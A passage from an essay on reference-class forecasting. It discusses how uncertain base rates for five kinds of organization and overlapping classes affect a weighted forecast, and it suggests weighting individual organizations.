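A forecaster with enough data could avoid personal ratings. *Empirical Similarity* (2012) points out that the theory behind similarity weights doesn't include a way to measure similarity, and proposes estimating the measure from past observations. In practice, this means finding the weights that would have best forecast known outcomes. This might be possible with the Stanford startups, but the other classes have too few comparable records.

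### Guessed base rates and double counting

Careful weighting can't correct a bad base rate, and the evidence for most of the five base rates is thin. Suppose the true rates are all near the bottom of their plausible ranges: 30% for startups, 20% for corporate laboratories, 15% for national laboratories, and 10% each for defense contractors and pharmaceutical firms. The example's weights would then give a forecast of about 20%. If all five rates were near the top (60%, 40%, 50%, 45% and 45%), the same weights would give about 50%.

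Disagreement about weights has a smaller effect than errors in the base rates. If one rater gave startups a weight of 0.2 and another gave them 0.6, with the rest split equally among the other four classes, their forecasts would be 31% and 38%. A forecaster who reports only the range across raters would therefore look much too certain. It is better to report a range that also allows for errors in the base rates, such as 20% to 50%, and to spend any spare time measuring those rates.

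The classes also overlap. A forecaster who counted Genentech as both a startup and a drug company would give one company's history too much influence. Overlap can also make the classes seem to agree more than they do, because both figures include some of the same organizations.

Weighting individual organizations instead of classes would solve this, since each organization would appear only once, however many classes it belongs to. It would also be closer to the film test, which weighted individual films rather than genres. Compiling such a list doesn't have to take years. McKinsey Quarterly reports that in 2004 Kalev Sepp, a former US Army special forces officer, compiled a list of 53 past counterinsurgency conflicts to guide strategy in Iraq, working alone for little more than 36 hours. (Lovallo put it at 72 hours in McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'*.) A list of 53 organizations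 would take longer, because someone would have to check all four indicators for each one, and records of safety staff's power will be missing for many of them.
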